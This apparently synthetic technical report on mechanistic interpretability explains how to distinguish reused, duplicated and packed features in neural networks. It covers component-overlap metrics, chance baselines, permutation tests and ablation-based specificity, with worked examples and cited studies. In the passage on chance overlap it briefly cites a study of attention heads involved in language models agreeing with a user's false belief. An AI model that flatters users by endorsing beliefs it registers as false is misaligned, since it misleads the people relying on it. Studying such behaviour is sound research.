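# Telling Features from Shared Components in Modular Neural Networks

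## Modules, components and features

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a neural network produce its output and what information each part carries. Researchers usually report a finding as a part paired with a meaning, such as a neuron that responds to French text. Such a pairing is complete only if parts and jobs correspond one to one, which ordinary training does not enforce. A single part often serves several tasks, two parts may do the same job, and unrelated jobs may end up in one part. These cases are all called overlap, but they have quite different consequences for anyone who wants to explain, edit or remove a piece of the network's behaviour.

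### Components and activation space

Most of the evidence comes from language models, which predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text. Nearly all of them are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, and every layer changes this list by adding something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer L as

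h_L = h₀ + Σₖ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ), for k from 1 to L.

Here h₀ encodes the token, Attnₖ is the contribution of the attention heads in layer k, and MLPₖ is the contribution of that layer's multi-layer perceptron, or MLP block. Attention heads mainly carry information from one token to another, while an MLP block transforms the information at a single token. Each neuron i in the block reads the stream, produces one number mᵢ (its activation), and adds mᵢ times a fixed output vector vᵢ to the stream. The block's total contribution is Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ plus a constant.

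A component is any structural part of the network: a neuron, an attention head, an MLP block, or one of the "experts" described below. Components can contain other components, as an MLP block contains neurons. A module is a group of components that someone treats as one unit, either because the designer built it that way or because a researcher found the grouping after training.

The activations of d neurons on one token form a list of d numbers, which is a point in a d-dimensional activation space. The residual stream has an activation space of its own, and so has each attention head. To compare two directions u and v in such a space, researchers use cosine similarity,

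cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

### Features, superposition and polysemanticity

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French" or "a bracket is still open". The usual model of a feature is a direction in activation space. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, write an activation vector as a sum of such directions,

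h = Σᵢ αᵢfᵢ + b,

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i, αᵢ is how strongly that feature is present and b is a constant. Barez and colleagues regard this linear picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They also cite representations that it describes badly, among them features that occupy a curved surface.

A network with no more features than dimensions can give each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some directions must interfere. The simplest useful example has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart: f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. When only f₁ is present, at strength 1, projecting the activation on the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding the negative numbers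 recovers the right answer. When f₁ and f₂ are both present at strength 1, the projection on each is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore causes little error as long as features rarely occur together, which is true of most properties of text. Spaces with thousands of dimensions also contain a great many almost perpendicular directions, so the interference between any two features can be much smaller than in this example.

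A component, most often a neuron, is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to one. Barez and colleagues' definition of polysemanticity also requires that changing the neuron's activation affect the behaviour tied to each concept. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons because there are fewer neurons than features, but polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Suppose that two neurons carry just two features, along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features because neither direction lines up with a single neuron. Chaudhari and colleagues make this point in general terms, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

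### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons are the wrong unit, a researcher needs some way to find the directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate model trained to rebuild a network's activations from a few entries of a long learned list. For an activation vector x with N numbers and a list of F entries, with F larger than N, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the encoder and the decoder as

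z = σ(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

The encoder turns x into F numbers, and σ sets most of them to zero. In the "top-k" version that Lasy and colleagues use, σ keeps only the k largest, for a fixed k. The decoder multiplies each nonzero number by a direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small. The list of directions is called the dictionary, and each entry is called a latent.

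The three directions from the example above make a tiny SAE if we use them as the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec, set the offsets to zero and keep one latent per input. The activation x = (2, 0) gives raw readings of 2, −1 and −1. Only the 2 is kept, and the decoder returns 2 × f₁ = (2, 0), which equals x. The SAE has recovered one feature out of three from a two-dimensional space. In a real network, nobody knows the directions beforehand, and a low reconstruction error does not show that the learned set of directions is the only possible one, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026).

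### Mixture-of-experts layers

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces some or all of its MLP blocks with a set of smaller parallel networks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix to get one score rᵢ per expert and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

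gᵢ(x) = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ).

It then keeps the k experts with the largest weights, a set T, and the layer's output is the weighted sum

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), over the experts i in T,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the weights come to 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the first two experts run and the other two do no computation at all. Some models rescale the surviving weights so that they again sum to 1, which here makes them 0.73 and 0.27. The routing sparsity, the ratio of active to total experts, is 2/4 in this case; large models go much lower, and Lasy and colleagues cite designs that activate only 2 to 15 per cent of their parameters per input.

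Without a constraint, routers tend to send nearly all inputs to a few experts, so developers usually use load balancing, which adds a penalty such as αNΣₑfₑPₑ to the training loss. Here N is the number of experts, fₑ is the fraction of inputs sent to expert e, Pₑ is the average weight the router gives that expert, and α is a small constant. Some designs also include shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores.

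The experts in an MoE model are modules by construction. Researchers disagree about whether they correspond to subjects or skills that a person would recognise.

### Reuse, duplication and packing

An example with two tasks and eight neurons shows how the cases of overlap differ. The first task is closing a bracket in program code, and the second is closing a bracket in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. The feature of interest is "a bracket has been opened but not yet closed". Neurons 1 to 4 have output vectors v₁ to v₄, which are perpendicular to one another and equal in length, and neurons 5 to 8 repeat these four vectors. A neuron counts as used in a task if its activation is far from zero.

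Under *reuse*, the same component serves the same feature in both tasks. Neurons 1 to 4 have activations (1, 1, 1, 1) whenever a bracket is open in code or LaTeX, and they write v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ to the residual stream.

Under *duplication*, separate components compute the same feature. Neurons 1 to 4 compute it on code, and neurons 5 to 8 compute it on LaTeX. Both groups have the same output vectors, so later layers receive v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ in either case and cannot distinguish the two sources.

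Under *packing*, the same component holds different features. The network has no general notion of an open bracket but has learned two narrower ones, "a function call is unfinished" and "a formula is unfinished". Neurons 1 to 4 carry both, with activations (1, 1, 1, 1) for the function call and (1, −1, 1, −1) for the formula. The neurons write v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ in code and v₁ − v₂ + v₃ − v₄ in LaTeX, and these two vectors are perpendicular. (Two features in four neurons are not yet in superposition. With a fifth feature, some pair would have to interfere.)

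| Arrangement | Neurons in common | Cosine similarity of the activations | Cosine similarity of what the neurons write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Duplication | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Packing | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The number of shared neurons is 4 for both reuse and packing, although the network has one bracket feature under reuse and two under packing. The number is 0 for duplication, as it is for two unrelated tasks. No threshold makes the count distinguish these cases, because it does not use the sign or pattern of the activations, or the output vectors.

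Ablation, which means removing a component to see what breaks, works better but still can't distinguish reuse from packing if whole neurons are removed, because setting neurons 1 to 4 to zero ruins both tasks in either case. A researcher has to remove a single direction inside the four neurons instead. Deleting the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) stops bracket closing in both languages under reuse, but only in code under packing, where it leaves the LaTeX activations untouched. Under duplication, the network has one feature in two places, but ablation can make it look like two features. Removing neurons 1 to 4 harms only code and removing neurons 5 to 8 harms only LaTeX, a pattern called a double dissociation. Researchers can avoid this mistake by matching features across the two groups, by what they write or, where both groups process the same inputs, by when they are active.

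### Brackets in trained models

Real networks show signs of all three arrangements, though rarely in pure form. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models short pieces of code that needed one, two, three or four closing parentheses. Each number of parentheses has its own token, so they treated each as a separate sub-task. They scored a component by whether its contribution to the output favoured the right token over the other three. In CodeLlama-7b, a model for writing code, one attention head out of 1,024 was right almost every time on all four sub-tasks, compared with 96 per cent for the whole model, which looks like reuse. In another model, Pythia-6.9b, they found two non-overlapping sets of four heads, and amplifying either set raised accuracy on the four-parenthesis sub-task to about 100 per cent. This suggests duplication, but it shows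 only that each set is sufficient when amplified, not that both compute the same feature.

A neuron in layer 19 of CodeLlama-7b is harder to classify. Its average activation was −1.04 when the text needed one parenthesis and 1.29 when it needed four, and because the sign flips, the neuron promotes a different token in each case. A count would only list it as common to both sub-tasks. The activations alone don't show whether this is packing, with two features under opposite signs, or reuse of a single feature, depth of nesting, with a low end and a high end.

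Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give an example closer to the code-and-LaTeX one in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. One piece in the first attention layers is active mainly on tokens between brackets, in both LaTeX and code, which makes it a candidate for reuse. Another piece of the same weight matrix is active while a left angle bracket remains open and also just after a backslash, which looks more like packing. Both descriptions come from reading the texts that activate each piece, so they are hypotheses about its role.

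The same model has two pieces, in the MLP blocks of different layers, that both promote the right angle bracket. On a test prompt, the model gave that bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one piece lowered it to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Each piece therefore matters even when the other is present. They are not exact duplicates, since the earlier one also feeds the later block. After the removal, the model shifted its probability to other closing symbols, such as the round parenthesis. The information that something is open evidently reaches the output by different routes from the information about which bracket it was.

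### Competing uses of "feature"

The classification of these cases depends on what counts as a feature, and researchers disagree about that. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes approaches that explain different objects, from single neurons to feature directions, circuits (sets of interacting components) and paths through activation space over time. Joshi and colleagues list four things called features: a neuron, a linear direction, an entry in an SAE's dictionary, and a node in a circuit. They themselves use the word for any subspace of a representation, meaningful or not. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a feature as an interpretable property encoded in neurons and, formally, as a direction.

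The definition of a feature determines which kinds of overlap are possible. If a feature is a neuron, packing is impossible by definition, because one neuron can never hold two features. If a feature is a node in a circuit, duplication is impossible, because nodes in two places count as two features even if they do the same work. Only a definition that separates the property from the component that carries it allows all three arrangements. This report therefore defines a feature as a property of the input that the network represents. A direction is the usual model of how the network represents it. An SAE latent is a candidate feature, and further tests must show whether it is one.

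A drawback of this usage is that a property may have more than one direction, so finding one does not rule out duplication. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, when a chatbot declines a request. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that increases or reduces refusal, but a model may also represent refusal in other layers and in other forms.

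## Counting the components that two tasks share

The bracket example showed that a count of shared neurons cannot distinguish reuse from packing. Researchers still tend to begin with a count, because it takes little enough compute to run on dozens of tasks and shows which pairs deserve a closer look. They score every component's importance for each task, keep the highest-scoring fraction, and compare the resulting sets. The same count can indicate a lot of sharing or almost none, depending on the baseline.

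### Scoring and selecting

Importance scores usually start from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, chosen so that the right answer changes. "The keys on the table" needs "are", while "The key on the table" needs "is". Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, give neuron i the score

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∂L/∂zᵢ.

Here zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the neuron's activations on the original and the altered prompt, and L is the model's preference for the original answer over the altered one. The derivative measures how strongly L responds to a small change in the neuron's activation. The product estimates how much replacing zᵢ with zᵢ′ would reduce L. Because this estimate is a linear approximation, a few passes through the model are enough to score every neuron at once.

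Suppose one neuron's activation differs by 1.5 between the prompts and its derivative is 0.4, so its score is 0.6. Another neuron's activation differs by 6, but its derivative is only 0.01, so its score is 0.06. The first neuron matters ten times as much for the verb, even though the change of noun alters its activation only a quarter as much.

Han and colleagues add up each neuron's scores over all prompt pairs in a task and keep the neurons with the largest positive totals, which support the right answer. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) ranks components by absolute value instead, so its sets also include components that work against the right answer.

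### The Jaccard index and the overlap fraction

For two sets of selected components A and B, the Jaccard index is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The overlap fraction divides by the size of one set instead, |A ∩ B| / |B|. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) uses this version to compare the neurons specific to different languages. When the sets are equal in size, an overlap fraction of f corresponds to a Jaccard index of f/(2 − f), so an overlap fraction of 0.60 equals a Jaccard index of 0.43. For three related tasks, reverse, swap and shift, *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports Jaccard indices between 0.36 and 0.42 and overlap fractions of about 0.60, measured against the smaller set. If one study reported only the Jaccard index and another only the overlap fraction, most of the difference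 between figures like these would come from the definitions.

Sets of unequal size are harder to compare. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits that were each just large enough to recover 85 per cent of the model's performance on a task. The circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71 per cent of the model's connections on average, and the circuit for a task about coloured objects contained 3.00 per cent. Even if the smaller circuit lay wholly inside the larger, the Jaccard index would be only 0.24. The overlap fraction relative to the smaller circuit would be 1, but a large set contains much of any small one, so a high value may reflect little more than the larger circuit's size.

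### Chance and the same-task ceiling

Suppose we select the 100 most important neurons for each of two tasks in a network of 1,000, and 24 neurons appear in both sets. The two sets together contain 100 + 100 − 24 = 176 different neurons, so the Jaccard index is 24/176, or about 0.14. The overlap fraction is 24/100, or 0.24.

Two sets of 100 neurons chosen at random from the 1,000 would share 10 on average, because each neuron in the first set has a 1 in 10 chance of being in the second. For two sets of K components chosen from N, the expected overlap is K²/N. The overlap follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. Its standard deviation here is 2.8, so the observed 24 is about five standard deviations above the expected 10.

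The other comparison sets an upper limit. One splits the prompts for a single task into two samples and selects 100 neurons from each separately. The scores are noisy, so the two sets differ even though the task is the same. If they share 60 neurons, then 60 is the most that one can reasonably expect from two different tasks. The observed overlap lies

(24 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.28

of the way from chance to the ceiling. Had the ceiling been 30, the same 24 neurons would have given 0.70, and the tasks would look largely alike. (The position also depends slightly on the scale: the same calculation with Jaccard indices gives 0.22.)

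In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ranked 768 neurons in a multilingual model by how much each one's activity varied with grammatical number. The top 100 for Spanish and the top 100 for French had 70 neurons in common, compared with 13 expected by chance.

Fewer papers report a ceiling, the overlap to expect between circuits for the same task. Hanna and colleagues provide a rough substitute. Their tasks included naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital. These are nearly the same task, yet the Jaccard index of their circuits was only 0.43. The median over all pairs of tasks was 0.11, which is less negligible when compared with 0.43 than with the index's maximum of 1.

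The chance figure can also be too low, because it assumes that any neuron could be on the list, whereas important neurons often lie in particular layers. If both tasks' neurons all came from the same 250 in the middle layers, chance alone would produce an overlap of 40, well above the observed 24. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared the attention heads involved in agreeing with a user's false belief with those involved in judging false statements. To account for differences between layers, Pandey shuffled heads only within their own layer, and the overlap remained significant in all eight models tested this way.

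Even so, overlap can easily exceed chance. In Pandey's controls, unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic overlapped at 4 to 7 times the chance level. The ratio to chance also grows with model size. Gemma-2-2B shared 13 of its top 15 heads between the two main tasks, about 12 times chance. Llama-3.1-70B shared a smaller proportion, 57 of 72, but that was about 56 times chance.

### Permuting the task labels

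With many tasks grouped by kind, researchers can test whether tasks in the same group share more components than tasks in different groups. An ordinary significance test would treat every pair of tasks as an independent observation, although each task appears in many pairs. A permutation test avoids this problem. Researchers compute the mean overlap within groups minus the mean overlap across groups, then shuffle the group labels among the tasks, keeping the overlaps fixed, and compute the difference again. They repeat this thousands of times, and the p-value is the proportion of shuffles that gave a difference at least as large as the original.

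A small p-value means that the grouping matches a real pattern in the overlaps. Shared computation may not be the cause, because tasks with similar prompts could also produce the pattern.

### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Han and colleagues applied this procedure, without the same-task ceiling, to six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters. They used 8 language tasks, 20 formal reasoning tasks (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 physical reasoning tasks (such as judging whether an object floats) and 9 social reasoning tasks (such as inferring an emotion). Each of these domains corresponds to a distinct network in the human brain, and the researchers wanted to know whether language models develop similar divisions. For each task, they used only prompt pairs on which the model got both versions right, and they kept the top 0.1 per cent of positively attributed MLP neurons,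 between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

The mean Jaccard index was 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. The difference was significant at p < 0.0001 in a test with 10,000 permutations of the domain labels. It appeared in every domain and every model, with overlap 3.5 to 5.9 times higher within domains than between them, depending on the model. Formal reasoning had the highest overlap within a domain, at 14.2 per cent, and social reasoning the lowest, at 8.6 per cent. Language tasks had the lowest overlap with other domains, at 1.0 per cent. The researchers also grouped the tasks by overlap alone, and the groups largely matched the four domains (an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

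In Mistral-Small-24B, each set had 1,311 neurons, so two random sets would share one or two. The average cross-domain percentage for that model corresponds to about 80 shared neurons, and the within-domain percentage to about 260. Tasks from different domains use mostly different neurons, but they still share far more than random sets would. It is unclear how large an overlap of 260 is without knowing how many neurons two samples of the same task would share. If that ceiling were 400, tasks in the same domain would reach about two-thirds of it; if it were 1,200, they would reach about a fifth.

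Formal reasoning supplies 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs, and several of its tasks are the same arithmetic written once in digits and once in words. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the within-domain average only slightly, to about 11.4 per cent.

Shared wording is a more serious alternative explanation. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template, so Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. The best of four text measures reached an adjusted Rand index of only 0.39. Sharing a domain still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for each measure, although the effect was much smaller with sentence embeddings (a coefficient of 0.14) than with the other three (0.38 to 0.47). Wording therefore probably explains some but not all of the pattern.

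Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but fails at the reasoning ones. The ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap was 2.67, and it fell to 1.57 without the language tasks. They conclude that the divisions depend on the model's ability to solve the tasks. The comparison can't fully establish this, because GPT-2 is hundreds of times smaller than most of the other models.

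As a stronger check, the researchers replaced the activations of one task's neurons with their values on the altered prompt and measured accuracy on a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 per cent when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 per cent when they were in different domains. The difference was significant in every domain except social reasoning. All six models are dense, so the study does not show whether a domain's neurons in an MoE model would be concentrated in a few experts or spread across many.

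### What makes a count misleading

The choice of threshold can change the result considerably. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with four thresholds. The last column below gives the Jaccard index that random sets of the same size would have.

| Neurons kept | Within domains | Across domains | Ratio | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
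| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

Larger sets overlap more by chance, but this explains little of the fall in the ratio. Subtracting the random value from both figures in the last row raises the ratio only from 1.4 to 1.5. Most of the change comes from weaker neurons that several domains share. The division into domains is sharp among the most important neurons but faint across the top 5 per cent.

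The choice of threshold can change which tasks look most alike. In *K-MSHC* (2025), a study of attention heads in Gemma-9B, grammar and arithmetic overlapped by about 20 per cent under a loose threshold, more than arithmetic and word problems did. Under a stricter threshold, arithmetic and word problems overlapped slightly more, by 10 per cent against 9. Overlap counts are also unreliable when the lists of components are very short. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the top ten heads for the same two tasks in two sizes of GPT-2. The tasks share five heads in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL. The two models may really differ, but with only ten heads per task, a few changes in rank could also produce much of the gap.

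The size of the unit matters just as much. If the 1,000 neurons in the worked example are divided into ten blocks of 100, and each task uses ten neurons in every block but shares none with the other task, the Jaccard index is 0 for neurons and 1 for blocks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a difference almost as large. With one attribution method, any two tasks in the Gemma-2 models had a Jaccard index between 0.62 and 1.00 when the units were whole components, while the index for neurons did not exceed 0.12 in any model.

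Some components matter for every task, and they inflate the overlap between all pairs of tasks. Suppose that 15 of the 24 shared neurons in the worked example are in the top 100 for every task tested. Without those 15, each set has 85 neurons and the two sets share 9, compared with 7.3 expected by chance, so nearly all the apparent similarity disappears. The effect can be smaller. Hanna and colleagues found that every MLP block belonged to every circuit. Removing the part common to all tasks cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median Jaccard index fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

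*CASS* (2026), a method for merging models, deals with such components by ranking each attention head by how far its contribution to a task exceeds its own average over all tasks. The top heads overlap little for many pairs of tasks, and moderately for coding and mathematics. This ranking is useful for finding what is distinctive about a task, but it is partly responsible for the low overlap, because no head can exceed its own average on every task. With only two tasks, a head above average on one must be below average on the other.

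A score may also measure how active a component is rather than what it does. Hanna and colleagues point out that some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A method that ranks neurons by the difference in activity between two kinds of text is likely to select these outliers whatever the texts are about, which makes the resulting sets overlap. Attribution reduces the problem by including the derivative, although different attribution methods can select different components.

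Activity is sometimes a good guide, however. Antverg and Belinkov compared their activity-based ranking of neurons with two rankings derived from classifiers trained to predict grammatical properties from neuron activations. They then shifted the activations of the top neurons to test whether the model would produce the same word with a different grammatical property, such as gender. For Spanish gender in an early layer, changing 50 neurons produced the same word with a different gender in 37 per cent of predictions with the activity-based ranking and 29 per cent with one of the classifier-based rankings. The other reached only 25 per cent, even with 80 neurons changed. The classifiers had found neurons that carried information about gender, but those neurons had less effect on the model's predictions. Another 12 per cent of predictions under the activity-based ranking went wrong in some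 other way, which suggests that those 50 neurons encoded more than gender.

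## Testing by ablation whether a shared component is specific to a task

Two tasks may share a component because both use the same feature or because nearly everything the model does depends on it. An overlap count does not distinguish these cases, but researchers can do so by removing the component and comparing how much performance drops on different tasks. A component has high specificity if removing it harms one task much more than others.

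### The specificity gap and double dissociation

The test starts with a circuit for each task, which here means the set of components that an attribution score ranks highest. A researcher removes task A's circuit, usually by setting its activations to zero, and records how far accuracy on A falls. She then restores it and removes the other tasks' circuits in turn, still measuring accuracy on A. If Δ(A, B) is the fall in accuracy on task A when task B's circuit is missing, then

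specificity gap of A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over all other tasks B.

Li and Subramani give this definition in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Suppose the intact model answers 90 per cent of A's questions correctly, and removing A's circuit lowers this to 30 per cent, a fall of 60 points. If removing B's circuit lowers accuracy on A by 55 points and removing C's lowers it by 65, the gap is 0, and A's own circuit matters no more to A than the others do on average. If those falls are only 5 and 15 points, the gap is 50.

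Removing any part of a network reduces its capacity, so some damage is likely whatever the part does. Li and Subramani therefore also remove random components from outside the circuit, matching its size and its mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. The extra harm from the real circuit is its necessity:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy.

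If the random set leaves accuracy on A at 75 per cent, the necessity is (75 − 30)/90 = 0.5. The formula does not involve the other tasks, so the result is the same whether the gap is 0 or 50, and a circuit needed for every task can pass this test.

The gap compares the effects of several circuits on one task. Comparing one circuit's effects on several tasks is riskier, because some tasks are more fragile than others. If removing circuit X lowers performance by 60 points on task A and only 5 on task B, X may be specific to A, or A may be a harder task that any damage disrupts. A double dissociation, in which removing X harms only A and removing circuit Y harms only B, makes the second explanation unlikely, because if A were merely fragile, removing Y should have harmed it too. Two positive gaps are weaker evidence than a double dissociation. If performance on each task falls 60 points when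 its own circuit is removed and 40 when the other task's circuit is removed, both gaps are 20, even though removing either circuit substantially harms both tasks.

### Six tasks in five language models

Li and Subramani ran these tests on five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3-4B. Five of the six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the science question sets ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. The sixth was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model must complete a sentence like "Ann and Tom talked before Ann gave the key to" with the right name, here "Tom".

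They applied two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks, 234 to 1,188 per model) and to single MLP neurons (about 229,000 to 350,000). EAP-IG multiplies the change in a unit's activation by a derivative, as in the formula of Han and colleagues, but averages the derivative over five points between the altered and the original prompt. RelP uses a similar product with a modified derivative that conserves the total attribution from layer to layer.

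The top 10 per cent of units were listed for each of 1,000 prompts per task. A task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these lists, and reuse is the average share of a prompt's list that belongs to the circuit. Accuracy was measured on 200 other prompts.

| Units | Method | Median reuse across prompts | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
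| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Whole-component circuits are stable from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit does almost as much harm as removing the task's own. The gap between the two averages 5.4 points with RelP, almost entirely because of the two Gemma models, where it is 13.1 and 13.7. In the other three models, it is between −1.0 and 1.1.

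This is partly because the units are large. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and a 10 per cent circuit has about 24 units, more than 90 per cent of which were MLP blocks when EAP-IG chose them. Any two such circuits must therefore share most of their blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for a random control drawn from outside the circuit. The circuit's measured necessity therefore probably includes damage that has little to do with addition. But the EAP-IG gap is also close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models, where attention heads make up more than half of each circuit, so the shortage of MLP blocks is not the whole explanation.

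Neuron circuits are far more specific, which fits with Han and colleagues finding that replacing one task's neurons did little harm to tasks in other domains. Part of the difference may arise because neuron circuits are also much smaller relative to the model, so ablating them removes less of it. In Gemma 2 2B, the average circuit under EAP-IG had 2,242 of 239,616 neurons, less than 1 per cent. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30 per cent of neurons per prompt instead of the top 10 per cent, the gaps fell to 18.1 and 14.8 points.

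The neuron circuits are not exclusive to their tasks either. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own circuit eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55 to 72 per cent of accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks. Removing another task's circuit still reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26 to 31 per cent. The difference is large but falls well short of a double dissociation.

IOI was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. An experiment with SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Removing the 256 latents that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100 per cent, but removing each prompt's own top latents lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, at least a 160,000-fold drop in probability. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from prompt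 to prompt. A circuit that keeps only recurring units will therefore miss these name-selecting latents.

SAE latents did not otherwise resolve the conflict between stability and specificity. Their average gap was 28.3 per cent of intact accuracy, compared with 29.7 per cent for neurons in the same model, and their reuse was 17.3 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for neurons. Their advantage was that their circuits had about a tenth as many units.

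### The shared core and the task-only parts

A circuit that is not specific to its task overall could still contain a part that is. To look for one, Li and Subramani split each pair of whole-component circuits into a shared core and the parts unique to each circuit. They removed each part separately, using only components that had appeared in the list for every prompt.

Removing the shared core caused the largest fall in accuracy on every task except addition. Only addition had a task-only part that was specific to it, and removing that part reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the other tasks, removing the task-only part reduced accuracy on different tasks about as much as on its own, or more. For Boolean logic, IOI and the colour questions, it did little more harm than removing random components. Li and Subramani suggest that these other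 task-only components are either noise from the attribution method or relevant to the task but not sufficient to support it.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads) belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. One head put 76 per cent of its attention on the beginning-of-text marker, a common pattern in heads for which the input contains nothing relevant. Another attended to the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in IOI. This could be reuse of one general operation, such as fetching the items the question is about. It could also be packing, because the attention pattern shows which tokens the head attends to but not what it outputs.

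Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies were too quick to interpret shared components as a shared algorithm, since those components may be necessary for any task. They also point out that low specificity need not be a defect of the circuits. A model that has learned general operations for retrieving and combining information would use them on every task, and the shared core would be worth studying for its own sake.

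### Disagreement between attribution methods

Changing the attribution method altered the list of components in a circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' whole-component circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

An overlap of 0.56 therefore depends partly on the use of EAP-IG, which tends to select MLP blocks and selects more components from early layers than RelP does. A claim that two tasks share certain components needs support from a second method, or from ablating the components on which the methods disagree. For neurons, the task matters at least as much as the method. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap index of 0.16, higher than the average between different tasks in every model, although the closely related ARC tasks reached 0.35 to 0.56. The main result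 on specificity is more secure, because both methods gave small gaps for whole components and large gaps for neurons.

### Reuse or duplication of a function

A high gap shows that two tasks depend on different components, but not that those components compute different things. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested this by giving small networks the same task twice. The input was four two-digit numbers, a, b, c and d, and the network had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. Each sum had its own input and output units. A network that reused its components would learn addition once and send both pairs through the same weights.

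To find the weights used to compute each sum, the researchers froze the trained network and learned a mask for each one, a list of which weights to keep. Training rewarded getting that sum right and penalised every weight kept. Inverting the mask then removes exactly the weights needed for that sum.

In an LSTM, a type of network that processes its input over several steps, removing the weights for a + b lowered accuracy on that sum to 2 per cent and left c + d at 100 per cent. Removing the weights for c + d lowered accuracy on that sum to 2 per cent and left a + b at 99 per cent. This is an almost perfect double dissociation between two copies of the same function, as in the bracket example under duplication. The effect was weaker in a simpler feedforward network, where accuracy was about 20 per cent on the sum whose weights were removed and more than 90 per cent on the other.

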